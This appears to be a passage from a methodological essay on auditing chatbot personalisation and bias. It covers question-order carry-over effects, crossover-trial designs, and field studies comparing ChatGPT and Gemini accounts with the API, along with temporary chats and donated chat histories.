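A shared earlier question can also hide a real gap. Suppose users ask, "I have mild chest pain. Should I see a doctor?" When they ask this first, the assistant says yes to 80% of men and 60% of women. When the auditor first asks about the signs of a heart attack from every account, the assistant says yes to 97% of men and 96% of women. The gap falls from 20 points to one, so the auditor reports equal treatment, even though women who ask only about their chest pain still get worse advice than men.

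Here the earlier question may have pushed both groups equally hard towards caution. But the men's score had only 20 points left to rise, so the influence could not raise both scores by the same amount.

Scores close to 0 or 100 may be common with yes/no questions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) studied the same small Qwen model whose carry-over Armstrong reversed. When asked directly, the model gave nearly certain answers on 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Kang recommends checking for such answers before interpreting the results. An auditor could then rewrite questions that nearly always get the same answer, since they leave little room for a gap.

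Earlier questions can hide gaps in surveys of people too. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said he was, and among people asked about Gore first, 68% said he was. Among people who had just answered about the other man, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap shrank from 18 points to three. The earlier question was different for each politician, whereas an audit with a fixed order would use the same one for every account, but the poll shows how much one question can shrink a gap.

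### Why twin accounts do not help

Twin accounts reveal neither error. The twin of a man's account also asks about burnout first, so it also averages 58, and the twin of a woman's account also averages 44. The 14-point gap is far above the noise floor, so the auditor becomes more confident in a false result. In the chest pain example, a one-point gap is within the noise, so the auditor becomes more confident that no gap exists.

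Adding accounts or running a permutation test does not expose the error, because these methods show whether chance could explain the gap, and chance did not produce it. To expose the error, the auditor needs accounts with the same personas that ask only about the raise.

Twins show how far conversations diverge by chance, but the amount can depend on when the auditor compares them. Two twin accounts may get similar answers to the first question and very different ones to the tenth. The auditor should therefore measure the noise floor for the tenth question after asking the other nine, in the same order as in the audit.

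### Changing the order

Besides waiting, researchers who run crossover trials have several ways to deal with carry-over, and an auditor can apply them to questions.

The simplest fix is to randomise the order. The auditor should use each random order for one man's account and one woman's account, so that neither group gets more of the orders that affect the answer by chance. This removes carry-over that is equal for both groups, but only reduces the unequal kind. With just the burnout and raise questions, the raise question would come first for half the accounts. The men would average 54 and the women 47, a false gap of seven points instead of 14.

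With ten questions in random order, the burnout question comes directly before the raise question a tenth of the time, and somewhere before it half the time. If the burnout question affects only the next answer, and no other question affects the answer about the raise, the false gap falls to 1.4 points. If it affects the rest of the conversation, the gap stays at seven points however many questions the auditor adds. Randomising therefore works better when an influence fades quickly, as on Google, than when it can last through one long chat.

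Balanced orders leave less to chance. The statistician E. J. Williams described a set of them in 1949, now known as Williams designs. For four questions, they could be:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each question appears once in every position and comes directly after every other question exactly once. If A is the burnout question and B is the raise question, B directly follows A only in order 1. Orders 1 and 3 are mirror images, as are orders 2 and 4, so A comes somewhere before B in two of the four orders.

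The German drug trial reported in *Left ventricular systolic function after inhalation of beta-2 agonists in healthy athletes* used four balanced sequences for this reason, with three men and three women following each one. An auditor comparing personas should likewise use every question order equally often for each persona.

Balancing the question order does not remove unequal carry-over. In the example, it leaves a false gap of 3.5 points if burnout affects only the next answer and 7 points if the effect lasts. But because some accounts ask about the raise first and others ask about it after each of the other questions, the auditor can estimate the carry-over and subtract it.

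### Adding carry-over to the model

To do this, the auditor includes a term for the preceding question when analysing the scores:

**Score = b + g × W + c + d × W**

W is 1 for a woman's account and 0 for a man's. Men score b when the question comes first, and g is the real gap. The preceding question shifts the men's score by c and the women's by c + d, so c and d are both zero when the question comes first. In the burnout example, b is 50, g is 0, c is 8 and d is −14, which gives 58 for men and 44 for women.

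The equal-exposure argument amounts to assuming that d is always zero. An auditor who includes c but leaves out d makes the same assumption.

The burnout question may change advice about a raise but not an answer about tides, so c and d can have different values for each ordered pair of questions. Four questions make 12 such pairs, and 120 questions make 14,280. With that many, the auditor would have to simplify, perhaps by grouping the questions by subject.

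*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), a study of experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, describes a more general model in which every earlier treatment has its own effect. Its simulations use a simpler version in which only the most recent earlier treatment carries over. That version suits an influence that ends quickly. In a single chat, the AI system still reads the first question when it answers the tenth, so the auditor would need to include a term for every earlier question or ask each question in a new conversation.

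Asking each account only one question avoids carry-over but yields few answers. With 120 questions and 120 accounts per persona, each question would get one answer per persona. If every account asked all the questions, in balanced orders, each question would get 120. Replaying a saved history through the API is a cheaper alternative.

### Testing for carry-over first

For decades, medical researchers tested for carry-over and then chose their analysis based on the result, which statisticians came to regard as a serious mistake. An auditor who has used balanced orders would be doing the equivalent by using every answer if a test finds no carry-over, and only the first answer from each account if it finds some.

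In the standard crossover trial, half the patients take treatment A and then B, and the others take B and then A. From 1965, following the statistician James Grizzle, researchers used a two-stage procedure. They first tested for carry-over, usually at the 10% level because the test was weak. If the result was not significant, they compared each patient's responses to A and B. If it was significant, they discarded the data from the second period and compared the patients who had started on A with those who had started on B.

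In 1989 Peter Freeman showed that the two-stage procedure as a whole produced far more errors than researchers believed, even though the first period cannot contain carry-over. Senn illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients, in which the treatments were equally good and there was no carry-over. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference in about 50 of them. Comparing the treatments within patients gave 50 false positives, using the first period alone gave 53, and the two-stage procedure gave 91.

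Most of the extra errors came from the 99 trials in which the first test had wrongly detected carry-over. In 48 of those, comparing the first periods then showed a difference between the treatments. This happens because the carry-over test compares the two groups' average results over both periods. If one group happens to contain healthier patients, its higher average may be mistaken for carry-over. The researchers then compare only the first periods, where the healthier group also looks better. Comparing each patient with themselves would have removed this chance difference between the groups.

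Some researchers still use the two-stage procedure. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* describes a plan to run two tests for carry-over and use only the first period's data if either was significant. Senn (2022) was still objecting to the procedure in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

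Freeman recommended a Bayesian method devised by Andy Grieve. In a comment on Senn's 2020 article, Grieve wrote that this method also had a major flaw, because it treated carry-over as unrelated to the size of the treatment effect. In a drug trial, carry-over is what remains of a treatment's effect, so it is very unlikely to exceed the effect itself. That argument doesn't apply to an audit, where the carry-over comes from the questions and the effect under test comes from the persona. A question about burnout could easily change later career advice more than a name does.

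An audit also differs from a crossover trial because each account keeps its persona throughout, but the two-stage procedure still causes problems. Suppose half the accounts of each gender ask about the raise first and half ask about burnout first. To test for unequal carry-over, the auditor compares the gender gap in one half with the gap in the other. If chance produces a large gap among the accounts that asked about the raise first, the test is more likely to report carry-over, and the auditor then falls back on the same accounts that produced the chance gap.

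An auditor who tests for carry-over at the 10% level and then for a gap at the 5% level will find a false gap in about 7% of audits where neither exists. Among those audits where the first test is positive for carry-over, the figure is about 25%. This inflation is smaller than in Senn's simulation, but the rate is still five times the 5% the auditor would claim. The carry-over test is also imprecise, so the auditor would need four times as many accounts to detect a 14-point difference between the two gaps as reliably as a 14-point overall gap.

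The auditor should therefore choose the analysis before collecting any answers. Measuring carry-over is still useful, but it should be done in a separate experiment, such as the one that compares "burnout" and "tides" accounts, so that chance differences between those accounts cannot affect the audit. Senn's *The controversy over the AB/BA design* concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carry-over. On a chat system where waiting does not work, the nearest equivalent is a tested reset or a new account for each question. An auditor who has to ask several questions per account can plan from the start to use the first answers as the main result and publish the later ones next to them, whether or not they agree.

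## Auditing the accounts of real users

Auditors can reset or replace only the accounts they created. When a real person lets an auditor use their account, the auditor wants to observe its history, so erasing that history between test questions would defeat the purpose. As with seeded accounts, the auditor should keep the existing history and remove only what the test questions add. But every test question may add something to the account, and the auditor has no saved copy to restore.

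These additions can also affect the account's owner after the audit ends. In 2025 Wang and colleagues had 800 chatbot users ask their assistants 13 questions, one of which began "I think I'm going to download a dating app." If ChatGPT saved a note about this on a married participant's account, the note could affect an unrelated answer months later.

### Matching each search with two fresh accounts

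Hannák and colleagues studied 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. They left the participants' accounts as they were and ran each search from two fresh accounts as well. Beyond noise, 11.7% of results differed on Google and 15.8% on Bing.

This design also gives some protection against carry-over. If the same two fresh accounts ran all 80 searches alongside a participant, an effect of one search on the next would have appeared in all three lists.

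The Google figure has a technical weakness because participants' searches had to use an unencrypted connection, while the fresh accounts used an encrypted one. Google switched off some kinds of personalisation on unencrypted connections. In a pilot with browsers that had no history, result lists from the two kinds of connection shared about 9.7 results out of ten, compared with almost all ten when both connections were encrypted. The unencrypted connection may therefore have hidden some personalisation and added differences unrelated to the user.

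On Bing, the most personalised searches included "job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion". Local branches of a shop could explain why results differed for many of the most personalised searches on Google, but not for these. The researchers did not know the participants' histories, so they could not say what caused the differences on Bing.

### Recording the searches people make anyway

Xing, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Exposing Inconsistent Web Search Results with Bobble*, avoided adding test questions to anyone's account by studying users' ordinary Google searches. Their browser extension, Bobble, recorded these searches in 2012, and a computer within 50 kilometres repeated each one without signing in. The researchers analysed 76,307 searches. By Hannák and colleagues' measure, 28.6% of the results had changed, more than twice the earlier 11.7%.

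They suggest that the difference comes from the choice of queries. Hannák and colleagues gave everyone the same list, whereas Bobble's users searched for things that interested them, often related to earlier searches, so their histories had more opportunity to affect the results.

That is plausible, but the comparisons also differed. Hannák and colleagues' fresh accounts were logged in, while Bobble's comparison computers were not, and logging in can itself change Google's results. Login status cannot be the whole explanation, because 59% of searches by signed-out users also returned different results from the comparison computer, against 64% for signed-in users. Bobble's repeat searches also waited in a queue instead of running at the same time as the originals, so Google's index could have changed in between. Ordinary noise was small, as the results differed for only about 1% of search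 terms when Xing and colleagues ran the same search twice in a row from one place.

Some of the 28.6% may also be carry-over from the users' own searches. If someone searched for "hawaii" and then "urban outfitters", the shop in Hawaii would have appeared in their results but not in the repeat search. In an audit of ordinary use, this difference is part of the finding because the user made both searches, but it is not evidence of a long-term profile.

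When an audit records natural use, participants search for different things, so the auditor cannot compare how the system answers two people who ask the same question. The auditor also sees everything the participants search for. A similar extension for chat would be even more intrusive, and a question copied to a fresh account would often make no sense without the earlier turns of the conversation.

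### Thirteen questions to ChatGPT and Gemini

Wang and colleagues used a fixed list of 13 prompts. Nine asked for five recommendations each, such as haircuts, films or companies, and four were benchmark questions about science and ethics. For all nine recommendation prompts, answers from participants' accounts varied more than answers from the API. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of the accounts' answers, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively.

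The researchers then tried to reproduce this variety without real accounts, by putting three kinds of simulated history in front of the question.

| Simulated history | What the model read before the question | Variety of recommendations compared with real accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Random history | A stranger's conversation, picked at random from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations | Lower |
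| Related history | A WildChat conversation close in subject to the question | Lower |
| Profile | A short description of an invented user, for instance a mayor who cares about public health, with five personal details | Usually higher |

A simulation can match the variety of real accounts without matching their content. In *Personalization Double Binds*, a follow-up based on the same field study, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tested a cruder simulation, in which the prompt states the user's race or gender. GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of simulated White users. In the field study, only one of the 400 ChatGPT participants received that recommendation, although 200 of them were Black. An auditor who relied on the simulation would have reported a large racial difference that real users did not experience.

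Simulated histories can also change answers that should not depend on the user. Wang and colleagues gave ten simulated users 514 factual questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash always scored lower with a user's random history or profile than with no user. The random histories were not meant to relate to the questions, so the extra text alone may have lowered the scores. A difference between a real account and the API therefore does not necessarily show that the assistant has adapted its answer to the person.

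### Did the 13 questions affect one another?

According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told participants to open a new chat for every question, and the survey presented the questions in random order. To check compliance, the researchers asked participants for links to three of the 13 chats and examined 50 of these links. Of the 32 that were usable, four (13%) showed earlier conversation. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 5% to 28%.

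Asking questions in random order usually protects against the carry-over effect, but less so in a study that measures how much answers vary. Suppose one participant asks which subjects to study at college and then asks about credit cards in the same chat. The assistant may suggest student cards, whereas a participant who asks about credit cards first gets ordinary ones. The study would count this difference as variation between users, even though the order of the questions caused it.

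Wang and colleagues write that their main conclusions do not require the questions to be independent. The Tesla figures support this. If 13% of the answers came from chats with earlier turns, and none of those answers named Tesla, the rate would fall only from 93% to 81%. If the share were 28%, the rate would fall to 67%, still far above the 35% they observed. Carry-over could matter more for questions with a smaller gap between the accounts and the API.

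Stored memory carries over into a new chat, and the researchers needed it on. They asked participants to turn it on if necessary, invited them to fill in their custom instructions, and had them ask "What is my name?" before the 13 questions. As a result, some accounts were already slightly different from how their owners normally used them when the test began.

Carry-over through memory was probably limited in April and May 2025, when the study took place. According to the follow-up, the list of saved memories was then one of the main ways ChatGPT personalised its answers, and 319 of the 400 ChatGPT participants were on the free plan. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats without a saved note, so the same 13 questions would have more opportunity to affect one another today.

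### What the gap can contain

The difference between 93% and 35% has several possible causes besides carry-over, the most obvious being memory. However, 40% of the ChatGPT participants had no saved memories. If ChatGPT named Tesla as rarely for them as for the other participants, saved memories could not be the main explanation.

A user's location can also affect the answers. Excluding answers that listed only chain restaurants, participants recognised recommended restaurants as local in 59% of ChatGPT's answers and 81% of Gemini's. An API request contains no location unless the developer adds one.

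The model version might also differ between the app and the API. The researchers selected GPT-4o mini in both, using a web address to do so in the app, but the same name does not guarantee the same version. Anyone repeating the study today would also have to account for OpenAI giving free and paying users different models.

A 2026 comparison of the app and the API by a different team, also Wang and colleagues, found that the app's own settings can change answers even on an account with no history. Answers to the question about dating apps suggest that this happened in the field study. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues report in *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the follow-up, that Gemini recommended an app aimed at queer users 39% of the time through the API. In the field study, only eight of 72 queer Gemini users (11%) received such a recommendation. If Gemini had been adapting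 its answers to these users, the rate should have risen, so hidden instructions or some other feature of the app are a more likely cause of the lower rate.

Fresh accounts in the app, like those Hannák and colleagues used on Google, would separate the app from the user:

**Account − API = (account − fresh account in the app) + (fresh account in the app − API)**

If fresh accounts in the app had named Tesla 60% of the time, 33 points of the 58-point gap would have come from the app and 25 from whatever distinguishes a used account from a new one. Those 25 points would still combine the effects of memory, location, subscription plan and carry-over.

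The auditor can also leave out the API and compare participants with one another, as the follow-up did for race and gender. Most differences were not statistically significant, but both assistants recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. An auditor can't tell from this whether Gemini responded to a name, a stored detail or years of Google searches, and would need created accounts that differ in only one of these to find out.

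### Fewer questions, in random order

Randomizing the order of the questions takes no extra effort, and balancing the orders takes little more. If the auditor records the order, they can also check for carry-over. With 13 questions and 400 people, about 31 people get any given question first, before the other questions can affect the answer. The auditor can compare their answers with everyone else's, though only a large effect would show up in a group of 31.

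Asking each person only one question would eliminate carry-over between questions. The 400 ChatGPT participants would then have provided about 31 answers to each question instead of 400. For a recommendation that appears 35% of the time, the margin of error would grow from about 5 percentage points to 17. That would be enough to distinguish 35% from 93%, but not to detect a modest difference between men and women.

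Recruiting more people is expensive because so many drop out. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished. Some did not want to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others lost patience with slow answers. People who keep private matters in their chats may have been especially likely to leave. If so, the study under-represents the accounts with the most information for the chatbot to remember. Morosini and colleagues point out that relying on recruits also limits which users an auditor can study. This sample consisted of Black and White men and women in the United States.

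Search audits could use longer lists because they were automated, and participants only had to leave a web page running. In chat audits, participants pasted every question and answer by hand. Jarin and colleagues logged in to their invented users' accounts and let software do the rest, but a real participant would have to give that software access to a private account. The follow-up also notes that OpenAI's terms forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically".

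### Two answers from the same account

An auditor can now use ChatGPT's temporary chats to measure how memory affects answers on a real account without adding to that memory. The participant opens two temporary chats, sets one to "Personalized" and the other to "Unpersonalized", and pastes the same question into both. According to OpenAI, only the personalized chat can draw on the account's memories, custom instructions and plugins.

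The same person requests both answers on the same plan, from the same place and at nearly the same time, so the model version, the app's settings and the location should affect both equally. OpenAI does not say whether an unpersonalised chat has access to the user's location, so the auditor can check by asking for nearby restaurants.

A single pair of personalised and unpersonalised answers is weak evidence about one person, because two answers can differ by chance. With many people, the auditor can subtract the share of unpersonalised answers that name Tesla from the share of personalised answers that do, and then compare the result for men with the result for women, for example. To compare whole texts instead, the auditor also needs a second personalised answer from each person to measure how much answers vary by chance.

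Each pair takes two prompts, so if people will paste only about 13 prompts, each can ask six questions in both versions. Collecting 400 pairs for each of the 13 questions would then require about 867 people per chatbot instead of 400. The pairs also miss any personalisation that continues when the setting is off. On Claude, every chat that reads memory also adds to it, so participants have to get the personalised answer from an ordinary chat and then delete that chat.

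### Donated histories

Pairs show how much stored information changes an answer, but not which information was responsible. To identify that information, the auditor needs to know what the account contains, and asking the assistant is an unreliable way to find out. In the field study, ChatGPT said it did not know the user's name in 39% of cases where the user had entered it in the custom instructions. When users had not entered a name, ChatGPT still gave 36 names, 15 of which were wrong.

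Participants can donate their GDPR records instead, as they did for Dash and colleagues. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a larger collection, from 300 users. Participants had to donate their conversations but could choose whether to include other files, such as profile details and uploads. The records included an identifier for each conversation, the time of each message and the model used.

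If participants exported their data after the test, the auditor could see which questions shared a conversation, in what order they were asked and which model answered. The field study had to leave these points open. Links to shared chats are less informative because they omit the list of memories used, which ChatGPT may show under an answer.

Many users will not donate their data. In a pilot, Wang and colleagues required ChatGPT users to share their saved memories, and so many dropped out that the researchers made sharing optional. In the main study, 21% of participants with saved memories shared them without extra payment, and 44% did so for an extra 40 cents. The small payment roughly doubled the sharing rate, but people who accepted it may not have considered what they were sharing. The shared memories included detailed health histories, illegal drug use and information about friends'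 children, who had not consented. *Personalization in Practice* reports that even the answers often contained personal details, so the researchers published only cleaned lists of recommendations.

Full conversations reveal more. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an analysis of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, found many health questions that included patients' identities, locations and stigmatised conditions. ChatGPT's memory summary is a less intrusive option. Users have been able to read it since June 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. An auditor who only needs to know whether an account mentions pregnancy could ask the participant to check the summary and answer yes or no. But the summary is incomplete, and the auditor has to trust the participant's reading of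 it.

The auditor can also replay a donated conversation through the API, adding one test question to each copy. Each question then follows a real person's history without being affected by earlier test questions, and the donor's account is left untouched. Replaying the conversation also sends the donor's private messages to the company again, this time from the auditor's account, so donors should agree specifically to that use.
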